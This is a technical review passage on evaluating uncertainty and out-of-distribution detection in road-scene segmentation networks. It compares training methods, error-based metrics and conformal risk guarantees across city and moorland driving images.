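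The same context can hide an unknown object. A network may label a grey crate as road with high confidence because road surrounds it. Galesso, Bravo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* that reliance on context affects how networks detect OoD objects as well as how they tell classes apart. Their method, MOoSe, combines representations that use different amounts of context. They report that even a simple combination consistently improved OoD detection and uncertainty estimation. One possible reason is that the crate resembles road only when its surroundings dominate the prediction, so predictions from a small area and a large one may disagree.

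Reduced resolution also spreads scores across edges. The network that Williams and colleagues use computes one feature vector for each block of four by four pixels and compares it with the class prototypes. It then interpolates the similarities at individual pixels by taking a weighted average of the nearest blocks. The table uses invented numbers to show the highest similarity to any class along a line of pixels between the centres of two neighbouring blocks. The road block has a similarity of 0.9 to road and 0.1 to every other class, the sidewalk block has 0.9 to sidewalk and 0.1 to the rest, and the horse block has 0.3 to terrain and 0.1 to the rest.

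| Boundary | Road block | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Road to horse | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the threshold γ is 0.6, the pixel halfway between road and sidewalk is uncertain, even though both sides are familiar. The pixel halfway between road and horse is also uncertain, regardless of which one it shows. If it shows road, an OoD benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

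A narrow band of such false alarms lowers precision most when the object is small. Suppose a detector flags every pixel of an unknown object plus a band of road four pixels wide around it. For a horse of 64 by 64 pixels, the band adds 1,088 pixels and precision is 0.79. For a crate of 10 by 10 pixels, it adds 224 pixels and precision is 0.31. The band hardly changes the false positive rate in either case.

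Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, try to remove false alarms at boundaries without retraining the network. They start from the largest logit L at each pixel, where a low value suggests an unknown object. Typical values differ between classes, so they adjust L for the predicted class c:

S = (L − μ_c) / σ_c

Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the largest logit over the training pixels that the network assigned to class c. Suppose the mean is 20 and the standard deviation 3 for pixels assigned to road, and 10 and 2 for pixels assigned to train. Judged by the raw logit, a dog pixel mistaken for road with a logit of 14 looks more familiar than a typical train pixel with a logit of 10. After the adjustment, the dog pixel scores −2 and the train pixel scores 0.

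Next they treat every pixel within eight pixels of a change in predicted class as part of a boundary band. They replace scores at the outer edge of this band with the average of neighbouring scores from outside it, narrow the band by two pixels and repeat, four times in all. Finally, they smooth the whole score map by replacing each score with a weighted average over a 7 by 7 grid of pixels spaced six pixels apart.

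On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, the complete method had an FPR95 of 21.5%, compared with 44.9% for maximum softmax probability. But the smoothing can make small objects harder to detect. For a pixel in the middle of a crate measuring 10 by 10 pixels, all the other points in the smoothing grid fall outside the crate. The central point has 16% of the weight, and the crate's surroundings have the other 84%.

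In misclassification detection, suppressing boundary scores can also hide real errors, because networks often mislabel pixels along edges.

### Pasted objects

Pasting an object such as a horse into a street image is an easy way to make a mixed image with exact labels. But unlike a real horse on a road, the pasted one may have a sharp outline, or colours and lighting that do not match the street.

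Comparing a detector's results on the pasted and real parts of Fishyscapes gives a rough check of whether it relies on these traces. The table gives results that Jung and colleagues list for three detectors. The first is an outlier detection head, an extra network output trained on Cityscapes images with ImageNet objects pasted in.

| Detector | FPR95, pasted objects | FPR95, real objects | Average precision, pasted | Average precision, real |
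|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection head | 0.3% | 19.0% | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Standardized max logits | 19.6% | 21.5% | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 39.8% | 44.9% | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The outlier head was almost perfect on pasted objects but only slightly better than standardized max logits on real ones. The other two detectors were trained without pasted objects and had similar FPR95 on both sets. (Average precision also depends on each set's share of positives.) One would expect this pattern if the outlier head had partly learned to detect pasting.

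This is not proof, because the head may have learned what cats and dogs look like, which would help little with lost cargo. Both animals appear in ImageNet and in Pascal VOC, the source of the pasted test objects. The pasted objects were also blended in to match Cityscapes, so some of the obvious traces of pasting may be gone.

### Separate, pasted and blended training images

Williams tested directly whether the way images are combined in training changes a detector's scores. He used labelled Cityscapes images as in-distribution and treated every pixel of every ImageNet photograph as OoD, along with the void pixels of Cityscapes. He compared three ways of presenting them:

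- **Separate:** each training batch contains whole Cityscapes images and whole ImageNet images.
- **Pasted:** a crop from one image replaces part of another, with no change to its colours or edges.
- **Blended:** the crop's average hue and brightness match those of the pixels it replaces, and blurring softens its edges. Williams calls this procedure OoDMix.

When in-distribution and OoD pixels come from separate training images, a network can succeed in training by judging each image as a whole, which is no harder than image-level OoD detection. When crops are pasted crudely, the network can find a crop by its edges and colours, then judge the crop and the background as separate images. OoDMix makes both shortcuts harder. It also pastes Cityscapes crops into other Cityscapes images and ImageNet crops into other ImageNet images, so the network can't infer a crop's source dataset just from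 the presence of the crop.

He combined these images with two training objectives. The KL objective trains the network to give all classes equal probability on OoD pixels. It differs only by a constant from the second term of the entropy-training loss that Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk used. The contrastive objective works on features instead. For two in-distribution pixels a and b with unit-length features z, the loss is

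ℓ(a, b) = −log [ exp(zₐ·z_b / τ) / Σ_{c≠a} exp(zₐ·z_c / τ) ]

where the temperature τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the other pixels in the batch, including OoD ones. The loss falls when in-distribution features move closer together and when OoD features move away from them. Nothing pulls the OoD features towards each other, which makes sense because a horse and a kettle have little in common.

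The table gives the AUROC for misclassification detection, using maximum softmax probability as the score. The test sets are Cityscapes, the three SAX areas and WildDash, a set of 4,256 labelled dashcam images from around the world.

| Training | Cityscapes | London | New Forest | Scotland | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet images | 0.824 | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.728 |
| KL, separate | 0.827 | 0.738 | 0.653 | 0.587 | 0.713 |
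| KL, pasted | 0.847 | 0.732 | 0.682 | 0.641 | 0.748 |
| KL, blended | 0.874 | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.751 |
| Contrastive, separate | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Contrastive, pasted | 0.848 | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.600 | 0.717 |
| Contrastive, blended | 0.759 | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.795 |

With the KL objective, blending gave the best result on every test set. The gain over separate images was small in London (0.738 to 0.777) and large in Scotland (0.587 to 0.760). Training on separate images gave worse results than no ImageNet training in the New Forest, in Scotland and on WildDash. The network probably learned to classify whole scenes by whether they looked like Cityscapes. A Highland road does not, so the network may have marked even its familiar parts as out-of-distribution.

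The network's segmentation accuracy supports this explanation. After separate KL training, the threshold that best divided correct from wrong predictions in Scotland marked almost every pixel uncertain. About 82% of the pixels were wrong, so the network labelled only about 18% correctly, compared with 39% for the network trained without ImageNet. The same calculation gives about 11% correct after crude pasting. Training a network to give equal probabilities on foreign images seems to have worsened its predictions on unfamiliar roads.

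The contrastive results are less favourable to blending. Training on separate images gave a higher AUROC in London (0.790 against 0.732) and on Cityscapes itself, blending gave a higher one in Scotland and on WildDash, and there was almost no difference in the New Forest. But each AUROC measures how well a network detects its own errors, and the two networks made very different numbers of errors. In London, Williams's figures imply that the network trained on separate images labelled at most 53% of pixels correctly, and the one trained on blended images at least 67%. Many gross errors may be easier to rank than the subtle ones that remain in a more accurate network.

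With the contrastive objective, crude pasting was worse than separate images on all five test sets. Putting both kinds of pixel into one image is therefore not enough to improve results if the boundary between them is obvious. Blending changed the colours and edges together, so it is unclear from this experiment which change helped.

Blending also mattered more than variety in Scotland with the KL objective. When Williams repeated the blended training with only ten ImageNet classes, about 13,000 images, the AUROC there was 0.754, almost the same as with all 1,000 classes and far above the 0.587 for separate training with all 1,000. In London, the AUROC with ten classes was only 0.726. With the contrastive objective, training with ten classes gave a higher AUROC than training with all 1,000 in both London and Scotland, but a lower AUPR. Williams concludes that variety improves uncertainty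 estimation, but AUROC alone gives mixed support for this.

He also trained a network with an extra output for OoD pixels, again on blended images. It scored well in London (0.785) and the New Forest (0.769), but worse in Scotland (0.677) and on WildDash (0.653). The extra output may have learned to recognise the pasted ImageNet material, which would not help much on roads very different from those in training.

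Williams also tried leaving the 20% of OoD features most similar to in-distribution ones out of the contrastive loss, to reduce the effect of familiar things in the ImageNet photographs, such as trees. This raised AUROC on all four shifted test sets, for example from 0.732 to 0.758 in London. But the rule also discards some of the hardest and most informative OoD examples, because similarity cannot distinguish a mislabelled tree from an unknown object that looks familiar.

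### Learning from unlabelled driving images

Blended images are still artificial. The second method in the thesis, γ-SSL, trains on real mixed images instead: about 100,000 unlabelled photographs from a SAX area. Nobody has marked which pixels are familiar, so the method uses agreement between two views of the same scene as a substitute for labels. Williams and colleagues describe each training step as follows:

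1. Take a random crop of a photograph, cut a smaller crop from inside it, and enlarge the smaller one to the same size. Change the colours of both at random.
2. Segment both views and line up the results where they overlap. A pixel is consistent if it gets the same class in both.
3. Choose the threshold γ so that the share of pixels marked certain equals the share of consistent pixels in the batch.
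4. Train the network to make the two views agree, but only on the pixels marked certain.

The loss in the last step is

L_c = Σᵢ Mᵢ · H[p′ᵢ, pᵢ] / Σᵢ Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is 1 if pixel i is certain and 0 otherwise, p′ᵢ and pᵢ are the class probabilities from the two views, and H is the cross-entropy between them. Labelled Cityscapes images continue to supply ordinary segmentation training and the class prototypes.

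For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 pixels are consistent. The method sorts all 1,000 by their similarity to the nearest prototype and sets γ so that the top 700 are certain. These may not be the same 700 pixels, so a few certain pixels may be inconsistent, and training pushes them towards agreement. The other 300 are exempt from this training, so the network does not have to assign a horse's pixels to one of its classes.

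Comparing the two views tests how much a prediction depends on context, because the smaller crop removes most of the surroundings. A model might label a strip of unfamiliar greenery as terrain when the road beside it is visible, but as vegetation when leaves fill the frame. But cropping also changes scale and colour, which can make the predictions differ too.

Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy. A network may label a bus stop as a pole in both views, and if the bus stop's features are also close to the pole prototype, training will make the network more certain of its mistake. Williams warns that such errors can compound. More agreement raises the share of pixels marked certain, so more mislabelled pixels receive the same training. Agreement is low at first, so the early steps train only on the most confident pixels. Additional loss terms keep features spread out, and the two views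 pass through different final layers. When Williams made those layers the same, almost every network collapsed and assigned most pixels to one or two classes, usually including road.

The method uses one threshold for all classes. Williams also tried a separate threshold for each class, reasoning that traffic signs vary more in appearance than roads, but the results were clearly worse.

Williams and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method. The table gives the AUROC for misclassification detection in each SAX area.

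| Training | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| Cityscapes images instead of unlabelled SAX images | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| No agreement training | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| Agreement enforced on every pixel | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Dropout instead of cropping and recolouring | 0.776 | 0.810 | 0.705 |

Replacing the SAX images with Cityscapes images cut the London AUROC from 0.895 to 0.793. This is slightly below the result with no agreement training, so agreement training did not help without unfamiliar images. Even with the SAX images, enforcing agreement on every pixel lost nearly all of the gain in London, presumably because the network then had to choose a known class for things that belong to none.

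Williams and colleagues take the result with Cityscapes images as evidence for training on near-distribution and OoD pixels. But the replacement removed both those pixels and images from the same region and camera as the test set. The network may have benefited from training on more mixed images, or just from training on images of London.

WildDash helps separate these explanations because none of its images were in the training set. A network trained on unlabelled images from London and then Scotland had an AUROC of 0.852 on WildDash, higher than the best alternative tested (0.803) and the best network from the ImageNet experiments (0.799). At least part of what it learned therefore carried over to other roads and cameras. Replacing the SAX images with Cityscapes images in the same way, then testing on WildDash, would show more clearly how much of the gain came from the unlabelled images.

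Williams and colleagues also conclude that it is best to collect unlabelled images in the area where the vehicle will drive, because this network did worse on WildDash than on the SAX images. The evidence is thin when WildDash is compared with Scotland, where the network had trained. Its AUROC was only slightly lower on WildDash (0.852 against 0.859), and its AUPR was higher (0.896 against 0.887). The two test sets also differ in difficulty. A fairer test would use the same test images and vary where the unlabelled images came from.

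### Choosing test images

Since a pixel's score depends on its surroundings, one photograph of a horse on a road is weak evidence of how a detector scores horses in general. A test set should show similar unknown objects in several settings, such as on tarmac, on heath and partly behind a hedge. It should also include familiar objects in strange settings, such as an ordinary car on a moorland track, to show whether the detector responds to the car or to the moor.

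Unknown objects photographed in place are better than pasted ones. If pasting is the only practical option, the evaluator can borrow the idea behind OoDMix and add a control by pasting known objects, such as cars from other Cityscapes images, in the same way and labeling them negative. If the detector flags the pasted cars about as often as pasted unknown objects, such as horses, it is probably responding to the pasting.

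Boundary pixels need a separate result, because a detector can lose precision there for reasons unrelated to unknown objects. Excluding them would be a mistake, because an exclusion band eight pixels wide would remove a crate of 10 by 10 pixels from the test completely.

For a detector that trains on unlabelled images, the evaluator should use one test set from the same area as those images and another from an area and camera that training did not include. The first shows how well the detector can perform with locally collected data, and the second shows how well it performs when the vehicle goes somewhere else. A random split of the frames would be misleading even for the first test set. The unlabelled SAX images come from video at four frames per second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Williams therefore removed unlabelled images that were too close to the test images in time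 or place.

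## Scoring uncertainty against segmentation errors

Misclassification detection replaces the OoD label with an error label, which records only whether the network's predicted class is wrong. This removes the need to decide whether a near-distribution pixel is OoD.

### Where OoD labels and error labels disagree

The table shows how an ideal detector would treat five pixels under each kind of label. The OoD benchmark in the table counts every pixel of a known class as a negative.

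| Pixel | Predicted class | OoD benchmark | Misclassification detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby car | Car | Accept | Accept |
| Distant traffic sign | Pole | Accept | Flag |
| Heather | Terrain | Accept | Accept |
| Heather | Vegetation | Accept | Flag |
| Horse | Terrain | Flag | Flag |

The sign is in-distribution, but it is so far away that the network gets it wrong. A detector that flags it has found a real error, which the OoD benchmark counts as a false alarm. The same happens with the heather that the network mislabels as vegetation. If the benchmark treated heather as a positive instead, it would match the error label on that pixel but penalise a detector for accepting the heather that the network labels correctly. Both heather pixels have the same OoD label but different error labels, so the OoD and error labels must disagree on one of the pixels unless the benchmark leaves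 heather out.

Yu and colleagues describe a similar disagreement in their bird's-eye-view maps. Their networks tend to misclassify familiar pixels near an unknown object and give them low confidence. This causes many false positives in OoD detection, so Yu and colleagues change the training loss to reduce them. In misclassification detection, flagging those pixels is correct whenever the predicted class is wrong. Their benchmark scores the two tasks separately, testing whether low class probability predicts errors and whether a lack of evidence for any class predicts OoD pixels.

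Other researchers have argued for error labels in image classification. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) study runtime monitors, which discard unsafe predictions before a system acts on them. They argue that a monitor should be judged by the incorrect predictions it discards, and report that very good OoD results can give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, calls OoD detection a rough proxy for model errors at best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training set, which is in-distribution by definition, often contains images that the classifier gets wrong.

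*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If a test image shows an ape of a breed that was not in the training data, people can disagree about whether it is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier called it an ape. The paper also points out that OoD benchmarks reward a detector for accepting in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong.

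They then compared confidence scores from several research fields under corruptions, unseen subclasses and entirely new classes. Maximum softmax probability, the simple baseline that most of the newer methods were meant to improve on, performed best overall. That result is for whole images and does not carry over to SAX, where γ-SSL had a higher AUROC than maximum softmax probability in all three areas. But it suggests that progress on OoD benchmarks had not reliably made detectors better at finding errors.

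### What the metrics compute

For a given threshold, every pixel falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. Accurate pixels count as positives, as in the Oxford group's earlier results.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Inaccurate** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Williams uses three measures at a single threshold. Misclassification-detection accuracy is the share of pixels in the two safe cells, accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain:

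A_MD = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

The F0.5 score combines precision, the share of certain pixels that are accurate, with recall, the share of accurate pixels that are certain:

F0.5 = 1.25·TP / (1.25·TP + FP + 0.25·FN)

In the denominator, one confident error counts as much as four needlessly flagged pixels. The third measure is the share of all pixels that are both accurate and certain:

p(a,c) = TP / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

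Williams reports the highest A_MD and the highest F0.5 over all thresholds, each with the p(a,c) at that threshold.

He prefers F0.5 for driving decisions because a robot that is confident and wrong about its surroundings can cause an accident, whereas one that is uncertain about something it labelled correctly is only slow. He recommends A_MD where later processing can remove confident errors. For example, a vehicle that locates itself by matching the scene to a map can discard matches that don't fit the rest, and a mapping system can take a majority vote over several views of the same place.

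He rejects calibration as the main test because it compares average confidence with average accuracy over many pixels, while a robot acts on each image as it arrives. A network that is right on 80% of pixels and gives every pixel a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot show where the errors are.

A hypothetical test set shows how A_MD and F0.5 can favour different detectors. It has 9,000 in-distribution pixels, 900 near-distribution pixels and 100 OoD pixels. The network mislabels 4% of the in-distribution pixels, 40% of the near-distribution pixels and all of the OoD pixels, so only 100 of its 820 errors are on OoD pixels.

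| Detector flags | Confident errors | Needless flags | A_MD | F0.5 | p(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 820 | 0 | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.918 |
| Every OoD pixel | 720 | 0 | 0.928 | 0.941 | 0.918 |
| Every OoD and near-distribution pixel | 360 | 540 | 0.910 | 0.956 | 0.864 |
| Every mislabelled pixel | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 |

A perfect detector of unknown classes removes only an eighth of the errors. Flagging all the near-distribution pixels as well removes more than half, but adds 540 needless flags. This scores worse on A_MD than flagging nothing, because 60% of the near-distribution pixels were classified correctly, but better on F0.5 than flagging only the OoD pixels. Flagging the near-distribution pixels is worthwhile if a confident error is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a needless flag (540 needless flags divided by 360 errors caught).

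### The reject-everything loophole

If a detector marks every pixel uncertain, TP and FP are both zero, and

A_MD = TN / (TN + FN)

which is the network's segmentation error rate. The worse the network is at segmentation, the higher its A_MD when the detector rejects everything.

This happened in the ImageNet experiments. On the SAX images from Scotland, the network trained with the KL objective and crude pasting had the best A_MD of the eleven networks, 0.893, but a p(a,c) of 0.000. The best threshold rejected essentially every pixel, so 0.893 is the network's error rate. The contrastive network that Williams proposes had an A_MD of 0.682 and a p(a,c) of 0.292, so more than a quarter of its pixels were both correct and marked certain. It ranks eighth by A_MD alone, and the top four networks all have a p(a,c) below 0.05.

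To deal with this, Williams strikes out results whose p(a,c) is too low, but gives no cut-off. A more general check is to compare A_MD with the larger of the segmentation accuracy and the error rate. Accepting everything gives an A_MD equal to the accuracy, and rejecting everything gives one equal to the error rate, so the larger of the two can be reached without an uncertainty score. Only the part of A_MD above that level is evidence that the score works.

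In Williams and colleagues' 2024 results, a detector based on feature distance had an A_MD and p(a,c) that were both 0.625 in London, which means that it accepted every pixel. In Scotland, its A_MD was 0.649 and its p(a,c) was 0.000, so it rejected every pixel. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 in both places. The ViM detector, which uses both features and logits, had a lower A_MD in Scotland (0.617) despite a higher AUROC (0.640).

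The check also affects how less extreme results should be interpreted. For maximum softmax probability on the network trained only on Cityscapes, A_MD fell only from 0.689 in London to 0.657 in Scotland. The network's accuracy was 57.1% in London and 39.4% in Scotland, which is enough information to fill in the four cells.

| Share of all pixels | London | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and certain | 44.4% | 16.4% |
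| Accurate and uncertain | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| Inaccurate and certain | 18.4% | 11.3% |
| Inaccurate and uncertain | 24.5% | 49.3% |

The detector beat the better constant answer (marking every pixel certain or every pixel uncertain) by 0.118 in London but by only 0.051 in Scotland. Of the pixels it marked certain, 29% were misclassified in London and 41% in Scotland. A_MD reflected little of this decline because there were more segmentation errors in Scotland, so marking a pixel uncertain was more likely to count as correct.

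F0.5 is zero when TP is zero, so Williams is wrong to warn that rejecting every pixel could produce a very good F0.5. In Scotland, the network with crude pasting had a best F0.5 of 0.253, against 0.691 for the proposed one. F0.5 still needs to be reported with p(a,c), because a network that labels 20% of the pixels correctly has a perfect F0.5 if its detector accepts exactly those pixels, even though the vehicle gets no usable class for the other 80%.

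Sometimes the two scores rank methods differently. In the New Forest, the γ-SSL method had a higher A_MD than mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout (0.796 against 0.748), but a lower p(a,c) (0.483 against 0.625). Williams and colleagues accept that the dropout network may be preferable because it provides more correct, confident pixels. The better choice depends on how much of the scene the vehicle needs to understand.

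### How much F0.5 favours precision

F0.5 does not always choose a stricter threshold than A_MD. Lowering the bar for certainty slightly adds a few more certain pixels, some right and some wrong. A_MD improves if more than half of the added pixels are right. F0.5 improves if the share that is right exceeds

F0.5 / 1.25

so the standard depends on how well the detector is already doing. If F0.5 is 0.9, at least 72% of the added pixels must be right. If it is below 0.625, fewer than half need to be, and the threshold with the best F0.5 is then at least as lenient as the one with the best A_MD.

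This is what happened to the softmax detector. The published values imply the following results at the two thresholds.

| Area | Threshold with the best | p(a,c) | Wrong among certain pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | A_MD | 0.444 | 29% |
| London | F0.5 (0.726) | 0.395 | 26% |
| Scotland | A_MD | 0.164 | 41% |
| Scotland | F0.5 (0.555) | 0.205 | 44% |

F0.5 led to a stricter threshold in London, as Williams intended, but to a more lenient one in Scotland, where confident errors were more common. Someone who knows how many times worse a confident error is than a needless flag can avoid this by minimising c·FP + FN, where c is that ratio. With c = 9, it is worth accepting a group of pixels only if more than 90% of them are right, whether the images show a city or a moor.

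Both metrics also use thresholds chosen with the test images' labels, so the published maxima are upper limits on what a vehicle would achieve in the same place.

### Objections to error labels

Changing the network changes which pixels are errors, so each network has its own set of positives and negatives. Jaeger and colleagues describe this as each method creating its own test set, and warn that a method can benefit from making the classifier worse. Suppose a detector separates a network's errors from its correct pixels with an AUROC of 0.7. A change in training then adds twice as many new errors, all of them so gross that they score higher than every correct pixel. If the other scores keep their order, AUROC rises to

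(1/3) × 0.7 + (2/3) × 1 = 0.9

although the network now makes three times as many errors and the detector is no better at finding the original ones. OoD labels, which don't depend on the network, avoid this problem.

Reporting segmentation accuracy beside AUROC makes the effect visible but leaves open how to weigh the two. Jaeger and colleagues recommend keeping the network architecture and training procedure the same across methods as far as possible, so that any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the uncertainty method. Scores such as softmax probability, entropy and feature distance need no retraining, so an evaluator can compute them all on one network and compare them on identical segmentation errors.

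A correct label on an unfamiliar pixel may be luck. A network that correctly labels a patch of heather as terrain in dry weather could label the same patch as vegetation in the rain, and a cautious designer might want a warning in both cases. Misclassification detection counts the dry-weather warning as a mistake because the label was correct. Testing on many images partly solves this problem, because they also include similar pixels that the network gets wrong. If the network is right on 60% of heather pixels and the detector gives them all the same score, accepting them produces confident errors on the other 40%. A_MD still favours accepting them, whereas a metric with a high enough penalty for confident errors would favour rejecting them. The objection to misclassification detection is therefore partly about how heavily errors are penalised, rather than which pixels count as errors. It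 still applies in full when the test images show heather only in dry weather, because the errors that would reveal the luck are then missing.

Scoring uncertainty against segmentation errors gives every misclassified pixel the same weight, so confusing terrain with vegetation beside the road counts as much per pixel as labelling a pedestrian as road. A moorland image can contain a great many of these terrain and vegetation errors. An OoD benchmark restricted to obstacles avoids this problem by ignoring most of the scene. With error labels, an evaluator could instead weight each error according to its true and predicted classes, but someone would have to choose the weights.

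Error labels also depend on the annotators. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* prefers them because the definition of OoD can be ambiguous, but class definitions can be just as ambiguous. For example, the Oxford group describes gravel roads in two different ways. A network that labels gravel as road is wrong if gravel counts as an undefined surface, but right if it counts as road. Dirt and gravel tracks are common in the Scottish images, so this decision could change the accuracy and every metric that depends on it.

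Void pixels need their own scoring rule because the void label covers both objects outside the model's classes, such as horses, and regions too unclear to classify. The consistent rule is to count every prediction on an unknown object as an error, since none of the model's classes is correct, and to exclude unclear pixels, where predictions can't be checked. This requires separate labels for the two kinds of pixel.

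Jaeger and colleagues suggest a compromise for testing on new classes. They keep the unknown images and the known images that the classifier gets right, and remove the known images that it gets wrong. The detector's score then doesn't depend on whether it flags the classifier's errors on known classes. In the invented test set, this would leave 100 positives and 9,180 negatives, and would remove the 720 errors on known classes, which would need a separate test. The result would show whether the detector can tell a horse from a correctly labelled road.

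### Risk-coverage curves and open-set IoU

A risk-coverage curve shows segmentation accuracy and uncertainty in one plot. Coverage is the share of all pixels that the detector accepts, and risk is the error rate among them:

coverage = (TP + FP) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

risk = FP / (TP + FP)

Risk is one minus precision, and p(a,c) equals coverage × (1 − risk), so p(a,c) can be computed from the curve. At full coverage, risk equals the segmentation error rate. With a useful detector, risk falls as more pixels are rejected.

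Jaeger and colleagues propose the area under this curve, AURC, as the main metric for any method meant to detect failures. It is the risk averaged over all thresholds, and lower is better. A detector with random scores has an AURC equal to the error rate e, because rejecting pixels at random doesn't change the share that is wrong. If coverage is weighted evenly, a perfect detector has an AURC of

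e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e)

Rejecting everything gives no advantage under AURC. The network trained with crude pasting had an error rate of about 0.89 in Scotland, so even a perfect detector would give it an AURC of about 0.65. The network trained only on Cityscapes had an error rate of 0.606 and would have an AURC of 0.61 even with random scores. AURC therefore ranks the more accurate network higher here, however good the other network's detector is, whereas A_MD strongly favoured the network trained with crude pasting.

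A single average can also hide a difference that matters for safety. Suppose one network is right on 92% of pixels and has random uncertainty scores, while another is right on 60% and has perfect ones. Their AURCs are 0.080 and 0.094, so the first looks better. But no threshold can reduce the first network's error rate on confident pixels below 8%, while the second can classify 60% of the image without errors. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that some uses call for a particular range of coverage or a single point on the curve. For a vehicle, useful points might be the coverage at 1% risk, or the risk at the lowest coverage that still lets it drive.

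Pixel-level risk and coverage are still dominated by classes that fill the frame, such as road and sky. Intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of segmentation quality, avoids this by scoring each class separately and averaging. For class k,

IoU(k) = TP(k) / (TP(k) + FP(k) + FN(k))

where TP(k) is the number of pixels correctly labelled k, FP(k) the number wrongly labelled k, and FN(k) the number of pixels of class k that did not get that label. The open-set version applies the same formula after the detector has rejected some pixels, and includes unknown objects. A horse accepted as terrain is a false positive for terrain, and a terrain pixel that the detector rejects is a false negative.

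For example, an image has 1,000 terrain pixels, of which the network labels 800 correctly and 200 as vegetation. It also labels 100 horse pixels as terrain. If the evaluation ignores the horse, the IoU for terrain is 800 / 1,000 = 0.80. Including the horse lowers it to 800 / 1,100 = 0.73. If the detector then rejects 90 of the horse pixels and 50 of the correct terrain pixels, the IoU is 750 / 1,010 = 0.74. Rejecting the correct terrain pixels cancels most of the gain from rejecting the horse pixels.

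Rejecting everything gives an open-set IoU of zero. The measure also shows which known classes, such as terrain on a moor, lose pixels to needless rejection. A_MD and AURC cannot show this. Like them, open-set IoU needs full class labels on the shifted images. It also needs a threshold, and a low value can have several causes. If the value for terrain is low, the network may have mislabelled heather, the detector may have rejected it, or the network may have labelled cows as terrain and the detector accepted them.

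### Guarantees when the pixel mixture changes

A vehicle's designer may want a promise about risk rather than a curve, such as at most 1% of accepted pixels being wrong. Conformal methods aim to provide this by setting the threshold on a labelled calibration set. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) applies the idea to street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon. The procedure is as follows:

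1. Fine-tune a segmentation network with evidential deep learning, so that one pass gives both a class and uncertainty scores for each pixel.
2. Group the calibration pixels by predicted class, since the true class is unknown on the road.
3. For each class, find the largest threshold at which the error rate among accepted calibration pixels is no more than the target α.
4. On new images, accept a pixel if its score is within the threshold for its predicted class, and otherwise give it no class.

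In the experiments, a pixel had to pass two such thresholds, one for expected entropy and one for mutual information.

The guarantee assumes that calibration and test samples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. It also holds only on average, so individual results can deviate from it because of sampling variation. As with error bars, the number of different streets in the calibration set matters more than the number of pixels.

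Exchangeability fails when the mixture of pixels changes, even if the detector treats each kind of pixel exactly as before. Suppose a threshold leads to these invented results:

| Kind of pixel | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 98% | 0.5% |
| Near-distribution | 50% | 10% |
| OoD | 5% | 100% |

The city street from the earlier example has 98.9% in-distribution, 1% near-distribution and 0.1% OoD pixels, and its risk is 0.55%, which is within a 1% target. The moorland road has 39.9% in-distribution, 60% near-distribution and 0.1% OoD pixels, and its risk is 4.6%. Both scenes have the same share of unknown objects, and nearly all of the additional risk on the moorland road comes from near-distribution pixels of known classes.

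Separate thresholds for each predicted class do not solve this, because the mixture also changes within a class. Pixels that the network labels as terrain are mostly grass verges in the city and mostly heather on the moor. Calibrating each kind of pixel separately would help in principle, but it would require identifying the kind of each pixel first, which is the detector's job.

The paper acknowledges that its guarantee may not hold under domain shift and recommends continuous monitoring and recalibration. Its evidence on shift is indirect because the second dataset, COCO, had different classes. The Lisbon classes were path, object and background, while the COCO classes were person, car, bus and background. Thresholds for path cannot apply to buses, so the experiment could not test how a vehicle's existing thresholds perform in a new place. SAX would allow a more direct test, in which an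 evaluator could set thresholds on Cityscapes, keep them fixed, and measure the risk among accepted pixels in London, the New Forest and Scotland.

Even in Lisbon, the reported error rate for accepted path pixels with SegFormer, one of the three networks, was more than a third at every target from 1% to 10%. That rate cannot describe the pixels SegFormer predicted as path when it accepted almost all of them, because its precision for path was 0.93 before any rejection. Its recall was 0.59, which suggests that the reported rate covers pixels whose true class is path, many of which the network labelled as something else. If so, the threshold was calibrated on predicted path but evaluated on true path. Calibrating on predicted path can limit how often the vehicle accepts a false path prediction, but it does not limit how often the vehicle misses real path.

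A vehicle can measure coverage as it drives, without the labels needed to monitor risk directly. In the invented example, coverage falls from 97% in the city to 69% on the moor. A sharp fall is a reason to stop relying on the calibrated threshold. Without one, the threshold may still be unreliable, because coverage also stays high when a network is confidently wrong about unfamiliar scenery. Restoring the guarantee requires enough labelled images from the new area to represent its mixture of pixels.
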